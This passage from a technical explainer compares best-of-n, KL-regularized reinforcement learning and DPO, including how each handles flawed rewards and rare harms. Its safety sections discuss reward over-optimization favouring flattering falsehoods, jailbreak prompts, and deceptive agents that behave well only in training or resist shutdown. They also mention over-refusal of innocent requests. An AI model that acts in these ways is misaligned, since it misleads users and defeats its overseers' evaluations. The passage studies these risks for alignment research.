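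Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n is always within one percentage point of this policy's win rate. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal policy wins 67.6%. At n = 4 the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%, and at n = 16 they differ by about 0.01 percentage points. For large $n$, nearly all the probability is on responses with $u$ close to 1. There $\ln u$ is almost equal to $u - 1$, so tilting by the log quantile is nearly the same as tilting by the quantile. (Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of samples, nearly matches the optimal policy according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).)

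A nearly optimal win rate doesn't imply a nearly optimal reward. Moving a response from the top 1% to the very top adds at most one percentage point to its win rate, but it might add much more reward. In the table for normal rewards, the tilt has a higher reward than best-of-100 but a lower win rate, 97.1% against 99.0%. The reward tilt is also the best policy for win rate only if the rewards are spread evenly over an interval.

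Best-of-n is therefore hard to improve on if only the ranking of responses matters, but it can miss much of the possible gain if the size of the reward matters too.

### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example of such a loss. A reference policy produces three responses with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 raises the second response's probability to 0.54 and the third's to 0.23. Its expected reward is 0.277, compared with 0.086 for the reference policy, and its KL divergence is 0.60 nats. A tilt with the same divergence gives the second response a probability of 0.18 and the third 0.41, for an expected reward of 0.373. Best-of-5 achieves only two thirds of the gain possible at that divergence, because it makes the mediocre second response much more likely. In this example the loss disappears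 only when $n$ is around 50, where both policies nearly always give the third response.

Soft best-of-n avoids the problem by drawing $n$ responses as usual but choosing among them at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/β). With a tiny β it is ordinary best-of-n, and with a huge β it returns a random draw. For any fixed β, it approaches the reward-tilted distribution as $n$ grows. The paper proves that

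$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{soft}}) \le \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\chi^2}{n}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the variance of exp(reward/β) under the reference policy, divided by the square of its mean. It equals the chi-squared divergence of the tilted distribution from the reference policy, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proposes as a measure of coverage. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the paper on soft best-of-n shows that no faster rate is possible in general.

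For the responses A, B and C from earlier sections, $\chi^2$ is 0.75 at β = 1, so 10 draws guarantee a divergence below 0.08 nats and 100 draws guarantee one below 0.008. The guarantee requires far more draws when β is small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\chi^2$ can be as large as $\sinh^2(1/(2\beta))$. In that worst case, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 nats takes 3 draws at β = 1 but about 55,000 at β = 0.1.

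The number of draws also rises steeply with the tilt's KL divergence from the reference policy, because $1 + \chi^2$ is never smaller than the exponential of that divergence. For a tilt at 5.9 nats, the bound can't guarantee 0.1 nats with fewer than about 3,500 draws. If the shift per token is fixed, the number of draws therefore grows exponentially with the length of the response. Choosing among several candidates for each token would avoid this growth. If half of sampled tokens are good, picking the best of four at every step makes 94% of them good. Reaching the same share by selecting among complete 100-token responses would take on the order of $10^{20}$ draws. However, choosing token by token requires a reward for every token, and most reward models score only complete responses.

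*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the optimal policy by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(reward/β). The divergence from the equally weighted samples is largest when all the weight falls on one response, where it equals ln 8,192, or about 9 nats, so the method can't represent a stronger tilt.

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, use a different procedure to sample from the tilted distribution without training. Starting from one response, they choose a random position, have the model rewrite everything after it, and accept or reject the new version based on the difference in reward and the two lengths. With more steps, the responses converge to the tilted distribution for the chosen β, whereas drawing more samples in best-of-n changes which tilted distribution is being approximated.

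### One β for many prompts

A single β shifts the policy further on prompts where the rewards vary more. With normal rewards and β = 1, the KL divergence is 0.125 nats for a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 4.5 nats for one with a standard deviation of 3. Best-of-16 has a divergence of about 1.8 nats on both, as long as repeated draws are rare. Faria and Smith derive an approximation in which best-of-n resembles a tilt with β close to $\sigma/\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ when the rewards are roughly normal and $n$ is large, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. A single β can therefore match a given $n$ on every prompt only if $\sigma$ is the same for all of them.

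Suppose the two prompts are equally common. Best-of-16 raises the average reward by 3.09. Tilting with a separate β for each prompt, chosen so that both have the same divergence of 1.8 nats, would raise it by 3.35. Tilting with one shared β and the same average divergence would raise it by 4.12, because nearly all of the divergence would go to the prompt where the choice of response affects the reward more. Most of the gap between best-of-n and the shared-β optimum in this example therefore comes from how they divide the divergence between the prompts.

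The shared β is better only if a wide spread of rewards reflects real differences in quality. If the reward model gives erratic scores on an unfamiliar prompt, reinforcement learning will change the policy most on that prompt, whereas best-of-n changes it no more than on any other. Gui and colleagues see a related advantage in best-of-n, which doesn't require estimating KL divergence. Such estimates are difficult for long responses, and an optimizer can exploit errors in them. In their experiments, response length varied widely in ways that the estimated divergence didn't reflect.

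### Extreme rewards

The theorems on long responses assume bounded token rewards, which excludes the cases where the two policies differ most. Since best-of-1,000 can multiply a probability by at most 1,000, it gives a response with a reference probability of one in a billion at most one in a million. A reward tilt with the same KL divergence, about 5.9 nats, can give that response a probability of about 0.3:

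$$0.315 \ln\frac{0.315}{10^{-9}} + 0.685 \ln 0.685 \approx 5.9$$

This happens if the response's reward is about 20β higher than all the others and the others are nearly equal. Soft best-of-n has the same factor-of-$n$ limit because it also returns one of its draws. It would need around a billion draws to guarantee that it comes close to this tilt.

When rewards are heavy-tailed, best-of-n is arbitrarily far from optimal in proxy reward. In the earlier example where a response scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, best-of-1,000 has an average score of about 13.5. Kwa and colleagues proved that other policies can reach any average score at a much smaller KL divergence than that of best-of-1,000. Best-of-n's lower proxy reward is an advantage if the extreme scores are errors.

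The factor-of-$n$ limit applies to each response separately, but many overrated responses can together be fairly common. Suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution and one response in 1,000 has a large scoring error, unrelated to its quality. Suppose the errors also vary so much that best-of-$n$ always selects the response with the largest error.

| n | Chance of returning an overrated response | Average true reward |
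|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

As n grows, best-of-n improves up to a point and then becomes no better than the reference policy. A reward tilt can fail sooner, since at the same KL divergence as best-of-100 it could return an overrated response up to 62% of the time.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a policy that accepts only responses scoring above a threshold. They assume that the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error whose tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's. As the threshold rises, the average true reward falls back to that of the reference policy, because an extremely high score is almost always due to the error. Best-of-n with a large $n$ behaves much like accepting only responses above a threshold that about one in $n$ exceeds.

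Kwa and colleagues suggest a bounded or light-tailed reward as a remedy. Best-of-n already has one, since its log-quantile reward is never above zero. This bound prevents the policy from reaching extreme scores with almost no divergence, but the overrated responses stay at the top of the ranking, so it doesn't prevent the decline in the table. Limiting the reward also causes problems when large values are real. In their example, a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

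If the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, Kwa and colleagues prove that the reward tilt does well. Its average true reward rises without limit as β approaches zero, provided that the true reward itself has no upper limit. Independence is essential. In their counterexample, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and only responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have errors, which are normal with a variance of 4. Strong selection then favours mediocre responses with lucky errors, and the average true reward levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but responses with a true reward near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score.)

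## What a shared optimum implies about safety

KL-regularized reinforcement learning and DPO have the same optimal policy under stated conditions, and best-of-n often comes close to it. For flaws in the reward, which all three methods exploit, it is largely right to infer that none is inherently safer than the others and that any difference in safety must come from finite samples, optimization dynamics, off-policy data or approximation error. The inference does not hold in general, because it depends on four premises and these causes explain the failure of only one.

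### The argument in full

The premises are:

1. The methods use the same reference policy, the same reward and the same strength of steering.
2. Each method reaches its population optimum.
3. Those optima are the same distribution.
4. The safety property in question depends only on the distribution of responses to the prompts under consideration.

If the first three premises are true, the systems give every response with the same probability, and the fourth then implies that they are equally safe. If the systems really do differ in safety, at least one premise must therefore be false, but the difference doesn't show which one. Equal safety doesn't show that all four premises are true, since two different policies can produce the same amount of harm.

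An observed difference may also be noise in the test. Suppose two models each respond harmfully to 0.5% of prompts, and a tester tests each model on 1,000 prompts. Each model averages five harmful responses, but the two counts differ by five or more in about 15% of such tests.

The four listed causes are all reasons a method can miss its own population optimum, which assumes unlimited data, exact optimization and an unrestricted model. Off-policy data belongs on the list because the proof for DPO needs comparisons that link all the responses, and a finite dataset from another model may include few of the responses that matter. The list of such reasons is nearly complete. The other three premises can be false even when every method reaches its optimum exactly.

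### Different rewards and different strengths

At β = 0.1, raising a response's reward by half a point multiplies its odds against any other response by 148 under the optimal policy. If two reward models' scores for a harmful answer differ by half a point, their optimal policies can therefore differ more than a hundredfold in how often they give that answer, even with no optimization error.

In a plain comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning, two rewards fitted to the same labels differ only because the data or the networks are limited, and the list already includes both causes. But developers may also collect different labels for each method, subtract points for long answers or add a separate safety score to the reward model's score. The methods then have different targets by design, and more data would not remove the difference.

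The strength of steering can matter even more. In the running example, suppose that C is a flattering falsehood that the reward model overrates.

| System | Probability of C | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.200 | 0 |
| RL or DPO, β = 2 | 0.353 | 0.084 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.488 | 0.361 |
| RL or DPO, β = 1 | 0.529 | 0.323 |
| RL or DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.801 | 0.915 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.972 | 1.470 |

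Comparing best-of-16 with DPO at β = 2 would make best-of-n look far more dangerous, while comparing best-of-3 with DPO at β = 0.5 would suggest the opposite. At roughly equal KL divergence, the methods differ by four percentage points. Researchers can match systems by KL divergence, proxy reward or win rate, and the choice can change the conclusion when the policies have different shapes.

### Best-of-n has a different target

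Best-of-n tilts by the log quantile of the reward, so its optimum is the reward-tilted distribution only in special cases. Even if the difference is harmless on average, it can determine how often a rare, badly overrated response appears. LawrenceC gives an example in a comment on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

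Suppose a model can produce a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000, all equally likely under the reference policy. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary ones, so the adversarial sentence appears about once in 10,000 responses. Best-of-100 returns it equally often. Under the reward tilt at β = 100, the adversarial sentence has a weight of $e^{1000}$ and appears practically every time. Holding it to one in 10,000 would require β of about 21,700, which would raise the average reward of ordinary sentences by only 0.04 points. No value of β usefully favours good ordinary sentences while keeping the adversarial one rare. Clipping rewards at 100 would solve the problem, because the adversarial sentence would then have no more weight than the best ordinary ones.

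Small errors in ranking can make best-of-n the worse method. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0, 2.01 and 2, and B is harmful. Reinforcement learning at β = 1 gives B with probability 0.53, while best-of-3 gives it with probability 0.66 at about the same KL divergence. These two examples support Buck's argument, in the same discussion, that we can't say which method an imperfect score degrades more without further assumptions about how the score and true quality vary together.

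### Safety beyond the prompts considered

The training objective is an average over training prompts, so a policy can respond in any way to a prompt that never occurs in training and still be optimal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly argues that if we know only that a pre-trained model was trained to predict, its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs could be anything.

A trained policy can also be far from the optimum on rare prompts, because they contribute little to the average divergence. Suppose one training prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt, written to get around the model's safeguards. If the policy's divergence from the optimum is 10 nats on these prompts, they add only 0.001 nats to the average. Best-of-n has no such gap between training and use, because it applies its selection to every prompt. It still depends on the reward model, whose scores may be unreliable on unfamiliar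 prompts.

Safety can also depend on how a model changes under later fine-tuning. Two networks with identical outputs can have different weights, so the same fine-tuning can change their outputs in different ways. For example, after a customer trains both on the same medical records, one might keep refusing dangerous requests while the other stops.

The methods differ most clearly when a model's weights are released. Suppose a reference policy complies with a certain dangerous request 20% of the time, and a reward model always scores refusal above compliance. Best-of-16 complies only if all 16 draws do, which has a probability of about seven in a trillion. Because the reward has only two values here, a trained policy could have exactly the same distribution, and users could not tell the two services apart. But best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who obtains them and samples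 once gets the reference model, which complies 20% of the time. The trained model's weights retain the safer behaviour until someone finds a way around it or fine-tunes it away. This advantage shrinks if the developer has also published the reference model.

### Why "approximately the same" is weak for rare harms

Even if all the other premises hold, real methods reach their optimum only approximately. A small KL divergence from the optimum limits how much common behaviour can differ, but it allows very large relative differences in rare behaviour.

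Let $p$ be the probability of a harmful response under the optimal policy and $q$ its probability under the trained policy. Group all responses into harmful and harmless ones. Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) \ge q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The two sides are equal if the policies agree on the relative probabilities within each group. The right side is therefore the smallest divergence at which the two probabilities of harm can be $p$ and $q$. When both are small, the last term is approximately $p - q$, and the formula simplifies to

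$$q\left(\ln\frac{q}{p} - 1\right) + p$$

If $p$ = 0.000001 and $q$ = 0.00157, the ratio $q/p$ is 1,570 and its logarithm is 7.36, so the divergence is about 0.00157 × 6.36, or 0.01 nats. Two distributions 0.01 nats apart can therefore give the same event very different probabilities, one in a million under one and about 1.6 in a thousand under the other. The log ratio for harmful responses is large, but those responses make up only 0.16% of the total, so it has little effect on the average.

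The next table gives the highest probability of harm that each divergence allows when the optimal policy's probability is one in a million.

| KL divergence from the optimum (nats) | Highest possible probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 0.49 | 5% |

The last row uses the divergence of best-of-100 from the matching reward tilt when rewards are normally distributed. Guaranteeing that harm is at most twice as likely as under the optimum would require a divergence below about 0.0000004 nats.

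A service that answers a million such prompts a day would give about one harmful response a day under the optimal policy and up to 1,570 under a policy 0.01 nats away. By the shortfall identity, the second policy's penalized reward is only 0.01β lower, or 0.001 at β = 0.1. At that higher rate of harm, a safety test with 1,000 responses would find no harmful ones about a fifth of the time.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters. If we average the log ratio under the optimal policy instead, a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a probability of harm of about 1%, because the responses that have become too common are rare under the optimal policy and so have little weight in the average.

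The guarantee is useful for common behaviour. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most the square root of half their KL divergence. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats therefore allows a difference of about seven percentage points. An exact calculation gives a slightly tighter limit: if the optimal policy flatters users in 20% of its responses, a policy within 0.01 nats of it does so in at most about 26%.

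Most policies near the optimum will be far from these limits, and a trained policy might even give fewer harmful responses than the optimum. But a small average divergence is not itself evidence that a rare harm has remained rare.

A bound on the ratio of probabilities gives better protection than a bound on their average log ratio. Best-of-100 makes any response at most 100 times as likely, so a harm with a reference probability of one in a million can rise to at most one in 10,000. LawrenceC connects this with quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the reference distribution, such as the best 1%. LawrenceC cites a 2015 theorem by Taylor that a quantilizer has the highest expected score of any policy that keeps the increase in expected cost within a given limit for every cost function. Setting such a limit doesn't require a list of possible harms, but the protection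 depends on how safe the reference policy is. If one in every 100 of its responses is terrible, the best 1% could consist entirely of those responses.

### Flaws that all three methods share

The argument does establish something important about errors in the reward. The reward tilt and best-of-n both keep the reference policy's proportions among responses with the same score. If $h(s)$ is the share of reference responses with score $s$ that are harmful, then

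$$P_\pi(\text{harm}) = \sum_s P_\pi(\text{score}=s)\,h(s)$$

The methods differ only in how they distribute responses among the scores. The harmful share of responses at each score, $h(s)$, is the same for all of them because the reference policy and the reward determine it. If $h(s)$ rises with the score, every method that shifts probability toward higher scores makes harm at least as likely as it was before steering.

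In the running example, where C is a flattering falsehood with a reward of 2, switching from reinforcement learning at β = 1 to best-of-3 lowers the probability of C from 0.529 to 0.488. Correcting the reward to −1 lowers the probability to 0.053 under reinforcement learning and 0.008 under best-of-3. DPO has the same flaw as reinforcement learning if the preference labels favour the falsehood. A different algorithm can reduce the damage by staying closer to the reference policy or by treating extreme scores differently, but removing the flaw requires changing the reward, the labels or the reference policy.

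This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Lambert applies it to RLHF and describes reinforcement learning as a very strong optimizer. Participants in the forum discussion disagree about whether reinforcement learning suffers more from this problem than filtering, which generates responses and discards those with low scores.

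The commenter davidad argues that reinforcement learning and filtering affect accuracy differently. Human raters sometimes prefer a well-argued fabrication to "I don't know". In ordinary text, however, good arguments tend to be more accurate, and a pre-trained model preserves some of this correlation. Davidad expects reinforcement learning to break the correlation by rewarding persuasive features directly, and expects filtering to keep it because every response still comes from the original model.

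Buck replies that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to the reward-tilted distribution, which doesn't seem to cause more of this problem than best-of-n does. More precisely, the equation above implies that reinforcement learning at its optimum preserves the relation between score and truth just as filtering does. Buck is not fully satisfied with this answer and wants one that doesn't rely on the KL penalty.

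Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, offers a counterexample in which a model has three parts. One makes responses both truer and more persuasive, another only truer, and the last only more persuasive. The model's output combines the parts using weights that sum to one, and training can change only the weights. The parts' contributions average 1, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the weights start equal.

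| Policy | Average persuasiveness | Average truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-36, approximately | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Reward tilt with the same persuasiveness | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Training that changes only the weights | 2.00 | 0 |

In Marks's example, training for persuasiveness puts all the weight on the part that is only persuasive, while filtering also increases truthfulness. The exact reward tilt does as well as filtering, so the harm comes from the model's inability to represent its target, which is approximation error and already on the list of causes. Paul Christiano, one of RLHF's developers, replies that with a KL penalty, the mismatch arises only when the model is limited in this way. Without a penalty, he adds, the comparison depends on the details of gradient descent. Marks doubts that the example explains much of the over-optimization seen in practice,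 because real best-of-n systems also over-optimize, and best-of-n doesn't have this problem in his example.

Filtering may also seem safer only because people use it more gently. Erik Jenner suggests that nobody filters hard enough to satisfy raters as well as a fine-tuned model, and that sufficiently hard filtering would break the correlation too. LawrenceC notes that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences 30 nats or more from the original model. Matching this with best-of-n would take on the order of $10^{13}$ draws per answer. Comparing ordinary filtering with ordinary reinforcement learning therefore changes the strength of steering as well as the algorithm.

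### Does RLHF produce a conditioned predictor?

A prompt conditions a pre-trained model, so it predicts what would follow in documents containing that prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and co-authors, asks whether RLHF also works as conditioning. Its RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that the trained model is still a predictor, restricted to a high-reward part of the pre-trained distribution. The alternative that most concerns them is that RLHF produces an agent that chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. Such an agent might be deceptive, behaving well in training only because this serves some other goal.

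A predictor and an agent could respond identically to every training prompt, yet may not be equally safe. With a predictor, developers can try to choose a safe condition and design the reward to select it. With an agent, Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect that changing the condition would stop it from pursuing its goal. They call the hypothesis that RLHF produces a conditioned predictor plausible but uncertain.

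The main argument for the hypothesis comes from the KL penalty. *Interactions with other approaches* (2023), a later part of the same work, relies on Korbak and colleagues' result that the optimal policy is a Bayesian posterior with the original model as its prior. If this holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. The paper suggests that stopping training early probably has a similar effect, although the formal result doesn't cover it. Regularization should also help, according to the paper, by preserving the model's general ability to predict, which it might otherwise lose.

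The Bayesian reading leaves open what kind of system produces the outputs, and it becomes less natural when β is small. A reader of the post asks whether the penalty used in practice is so weak that training resembles updating on a dataset with every example repeated 50 times. With Korbak and colleagues' log-probability reward for inoffensive text, β = 1 gives ordinary conditioning. At β = 0.02, the likelihood is raised to the 50th power, so a text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive gets 0.5% of the weight of one that is certain to be inoffensive.

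Even a perfect predictor might implement the wrong condition. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a reward for helpfulness could select "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Suppose that the original model assigns the honest assistant nine times the probability of the pretender, and that both give the same answers in training. Tilting by reward then leaves the odds at nine to one, because both receive the same reward. They might behave differently only on other prompts. To make the condition clearer, *Interactions with other approaches* recommends setting the reward to the log of a human's estimated probability that a response has some definite property, or at least using a bounded reward.

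One reason to doubt that trained models match the posterior is mode collapse, in which a fine-tuned model settles on a narrow set of high-reward responses. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to avoid harm by refusing even innocent requests. They think the posterior should not collapse in this way, so they take collapse as a hint that trained models may also differ from the posterior in more troubling ways. They don't consider collapse a problem in itself, and think it could be a safety advantage if it stops a model from producing text that no human would write. Collapse is weak evidence of a difference, though, because the posterior is itself very narrow at a small β, so a narrow policy may have reached its optimum. Better evidence would be a policy that drops one of two equally rewarded answers, since the optimum keeps such answers in their original proportions.

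*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes two serious difficulties, both ways in which training might turn a predictor into an agent. First, a model needs some machinery for planning in order to predict people, and gradient descent could reuse this machinery to choose the model's own outputs. Second, a complicated condition such as "a helpful assistant of exactly this kind" might be harder to encode in the weights than an agent with a simple goal that works out what earns reward. A KL penalty helps more in the first case, where the starting point strongly influences the result.

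*Open problems* (2023), the final part of the work, proposes several tests. Researchers could check whether a prompt can make the pre-trained model do everything the RLHF model does, or how easily further fine-tuning restores the original predictions. They could also test for signs of agency, such as resisting shutdown. But a predictor that imitates an agent would show the same signs, so the paper proposes comparing the model's answers with those of humans. Behavioural tests can't rule out deception, because a deceptive model could give whatever answers the testers wanted.

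Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a related account in *The Persona Selection Model*, in which pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite evidence from models' behaviour, generalization and internals. They leave open how exhaustive this account is, and especially whether there are sources of agency outside the Assistant.

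### Equal outputs from different computations

The opposing view is that a distribution over responses omits something important about the system that produces it. One network may answer a question by working out what is true, and another by working out what the rater believes. Observers who see only answers to questions the rater gets right can't tell the networks apart, but the answers will differ when the rater is mistaken.

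Jenner applies this idea to reinforcement learning. If a model has partly separate mechanisms for producing true answers and highly rated ones, changing the weights could strengthen the mechanism for high ratings without strengthening the one for truth, while filtering changes neither. His simplified version treats rating and truthfulness as normally distributed. If their correlation is 0.5, choosing the highest rated of 1,000 responses raises the rating by 3.24 standard deviations on average and truthfulness by 1.62. Training could raise the average rating by the same amount without changing truthfulness.

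An exact KL penalty would discourage that solution. Shifting only the rating requires a KL divergence of 7.0 nats, whereas the reward tilt reaches the same rating with 5.2 nats and also raises truthfulness by 1.62. Jenner became less sure of his argument when he recalled the Bayesian result. His concern is still reasonable when the penalty is weak, when training stops far from the optimum, or for prompts where the penalty was never applied.

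Replacing reinforcement learning with supervised training doesn't resolve the safety question either. OpenAI's FeedME method fine-tunes a model on its own highly rated outputs. Hubinger and colleagues consider this essentially the same as making the reinforcement learning update directly, because the data no longer represents ordinary text from the world. A developer who trains a model to imitate best-of-n therefore loses best-of-n's only internal guarantee, that the network itself is unchanged.

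## Differences from finite samples and limited models

A policy network may be unable to represent the reward-tilted distribution, and a finite set of preference labels never determines the reward exactly. Either limitation can lead reinforcement learning and DPO to different policies, even though they share an optimum. Reinforcement learning tends to do better when the policy network is the more limited model, and DPO when the reward model is. Best-of-n doesn't train a policy, which removes one source of error, but its output depends entirely on the reward model and the responses it happens to sample.

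### Three measures of closeness

A target distribution over responses is realizable if some setting of the network's parameters produces it. Otherwise the network is misspecified, and training can at best find a nearby distribution. The remaining distance to the target is approximation error, which more data does not reduce.

The methods end at different points because they measure closeness differently. By the shortfall identity, reinforcement learning finds the policy in the available class $\Pi$ that minimizes

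$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

DPO compares predicted labels instead of distributions over responses. Let $p(y,y')$ be the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, let $\hat p_\pi(y,y')$ be the probability that the policy's implicit rewards predict, and let $w(y,y')$ be the share of comparisons that involve this pair. DPO minimizes

$$\sum_{y,y'} w(y,y')\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y,y') \,\|\, \hat p_\pi(y,y')\big)$$

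A developer can also train a model to imitate best-of-n by supervised training on its outputs. That makes the outputs as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi)$$

Reinforcement learning and imitation of best-of-n each minimize a KL divergence averaged over prompts, but they take the two distributions in opposite order. Reinforcement learning heavily penalizes responses that the optimum rarely gives, so a limited policy may drop some good responses to avoid bad ones. Under imitation, the heavy penalty is for missing anything that best-of-n returns, so a limited policy may cover all of those responses and some bad ones too.

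*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model as two steps. The first fits a reward model to the labels, and the second finds the available policy closest to that reward model's optimum.

### One parameter for two prompts

Suppose a harmless question and a dangerous request are equally common, and a small model cannot distinguish them. Its only parameter is $q$, the probability of refusing either one. The reference policy refuses half the time and β = 1. Refusing the dangerous request earns 3 points more than complying, and answering the harmless question earns 1 point more than refusing. The optimal unrestricted policy would refuse the dangerous request with probability 0.953 and the harmless question with probability 0.269.

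Reinforcement learning averages the log-odds of these two targets, 3 and −1, to get 1, so $q$ = 0.731. DPO averages the preference probabilities, 0.953 and 0.269, which gives $q$ = 0.611. Best-of-4 refuses the dangerous request 94% of the time and the harmless question 6% of the time, so a model that imitates it ends at its starting value of $q$ = 0.5.

| Training method | q | Penalized reward | DPO loss | Imitation loss |
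|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.731 | 1.120 | 0.703 | 0.813 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 1.086 | 0.668 | 0.718 |
| Imitation of best-of-4 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Each method has the best value in its own column. The reinforcement learning policy even has a higher DPO loss than the unchanged reference policy (last row).

The methods also respond differently to the size of a reward difference. If refusing the dangerous request earns 10 points more rather than 3, reinforcement learning raises $q$ to 0.989, so the model also refuses nearly every harmless question. DPO reaches only 0.634, because a preference probability cannot exceed one, and imitation stays at 0.5, because best-of-n depends only on how rewards rank. This comparison assumes that the reward model has learned the 10-point difference. With a difference that large, raters would choose the worse response about once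 in 22,000 comparisons, so few datasets could distinguish 10 points from 7.

The mix of data also matters. With the original rewards, DPO's refusal rate falls to 0.337 if nine in ten labels concern the harmless question. In reinforcement learning, $q$ similarly falls to 0.354 if nine in ten training prompts are harmless, but a developer can change the mix of prompts without collecting new labels. These figures come from an invented example, not a measurement, but they suggest that a model too small to separate two kinds of request may become less safe when harmless examples dominate its data.

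### Which part is too weak

Shi and colleagues work out which method performs best when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited. They assume unlimited labels and exact optimization, and compare the methods by true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can represent the true reward | Can represent the optimum | Both methods reach the optimum |
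| Can represent the true reward | Too limited | Reinforcement learning finds the best available policy; DPO can do worse |
| Too limited | Can represent the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum; reinforcement learning can do worse |
| Too limited | Too limited | Either can win; they tie if both can express the same reward differences |

One example of a good reward model with a limited policy has two equally good responses and a bad one. The reference policy gives all three the same probability. The policy has one parameter, $x$, and the probabilities of Good 1, Good 2 and Bad are proportional to $e^{x/2}$, $e^{-x/2}$ and 1. It can therefore make Good 1 more likely only by making Good 2 less likely. In one version, β = 1, each good response has a reward 12 points higher than the bad one, and $x$ must lie between −4 and 4.

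Reinforcement learning moves to $x = 4$, one end of the range, where the policy gives Good 1 with probability 0.867, Good 2 with 0.016 and Bad with 0.117, for a penalized reward of 9.93. DPO stays at $x = 0$, where Bad has a probability of one third and the penalized reward is 8. Raters split evenly between the two good responses, so any other value of $x$ predicts those labels less well. The comparisons with Bad don't move $x$ away from 0 either, because those with Good 1 push it up as much as those with Good 2 push it down.

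Online DPO, which draws new pairs from the current policy during training and collects labels for them, may not fix this. Shi and colleagues test a sampler called PILAF, which draws some pairs from the current policy and others from two altered versions of that policy, one closer to the reference policy and one further from it. They prove that the gradient of online DPO with this sampler approximates the gradient of the penalized reward if the implicit reward is already close to the true one. The approximation gets worse as rewards grow or as the implicit reward fits the true one less well, and a limited policy can make a good fit impossible.

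In the example, online DPO also returns to $x = 0$. At $x = 2$, the policy predicts that 88% of raters prefer Good 1 to Good 2, when only half do. With PILAF's sampling weights, the labels that pull $x$ back toward zero then have about 2.3 times the effect of those that push it further away. New samples change how much each comparison counts, but online DPO still has to match the raters' even split between the good responses, whereas reinforcement learning can depart from that split to make the bad response rarer.

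However, the gap appears only when the reward difference is large. At β = 1, reinforcement learning also stays at $x = 0$ unless the good responses' reward is more than 3 points higher, which corresponds to raters preferring them more than 95% of the time.

DPO does better than reinforcement learning when the reward model is limited instead of the policy. Shi and colleagues show this with the same three responses. The policy can now represent any distribution, but the reward model must score Bad halfway between Good 1 and Good 2. The best fit gives all three the same score, so reinforcement learning returns the reference policy, which gives the bad response a third of the time. DPO reaches the true optimum, which gives the bad response about three times in a million when the good responses lead by 12 points.

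When the reward model and the policy are both too limited but can express the same reward differences, reinforcement learning and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. In an example with three responses, Good 1, Good 2 and Bad, whose rewards are 24, 12 and 0, ordinary DPO gives Good 1 a probability of about 0.59, and online DPO raises it to 0.87. But online DPO uses new labels on the current policy's responses, which the other two methods don't have. A developer could also use such labels to improve the reward model.

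If the reward model and the policy are not equally flexible, the outcome varies from case to case. A larger class of reward models can make the final policy worse. In one constructed example, the best-fitting reward exaggerates the difference between good and bad responses, so reinforcement learning moves the policy too far from the reference policy.

### Small experiments on the four cases

Shi and colleagues also tested these predictions with GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, and prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers. They used an existing harmlessness reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the learned reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They compared reinforcement learning with online DPO and repeated each run with three random seeds.

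Reinforcement learning performed better than online DPO when it had the true reward and a weakened policy. Online DPO performed better when only the reward model was weak, and also when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially poor reward model. With neither part weakened, reinforcement learning gained an advantage as they scaled the rewards up from 0.4 to 4 times their original size, as the result about the gradient predicts.

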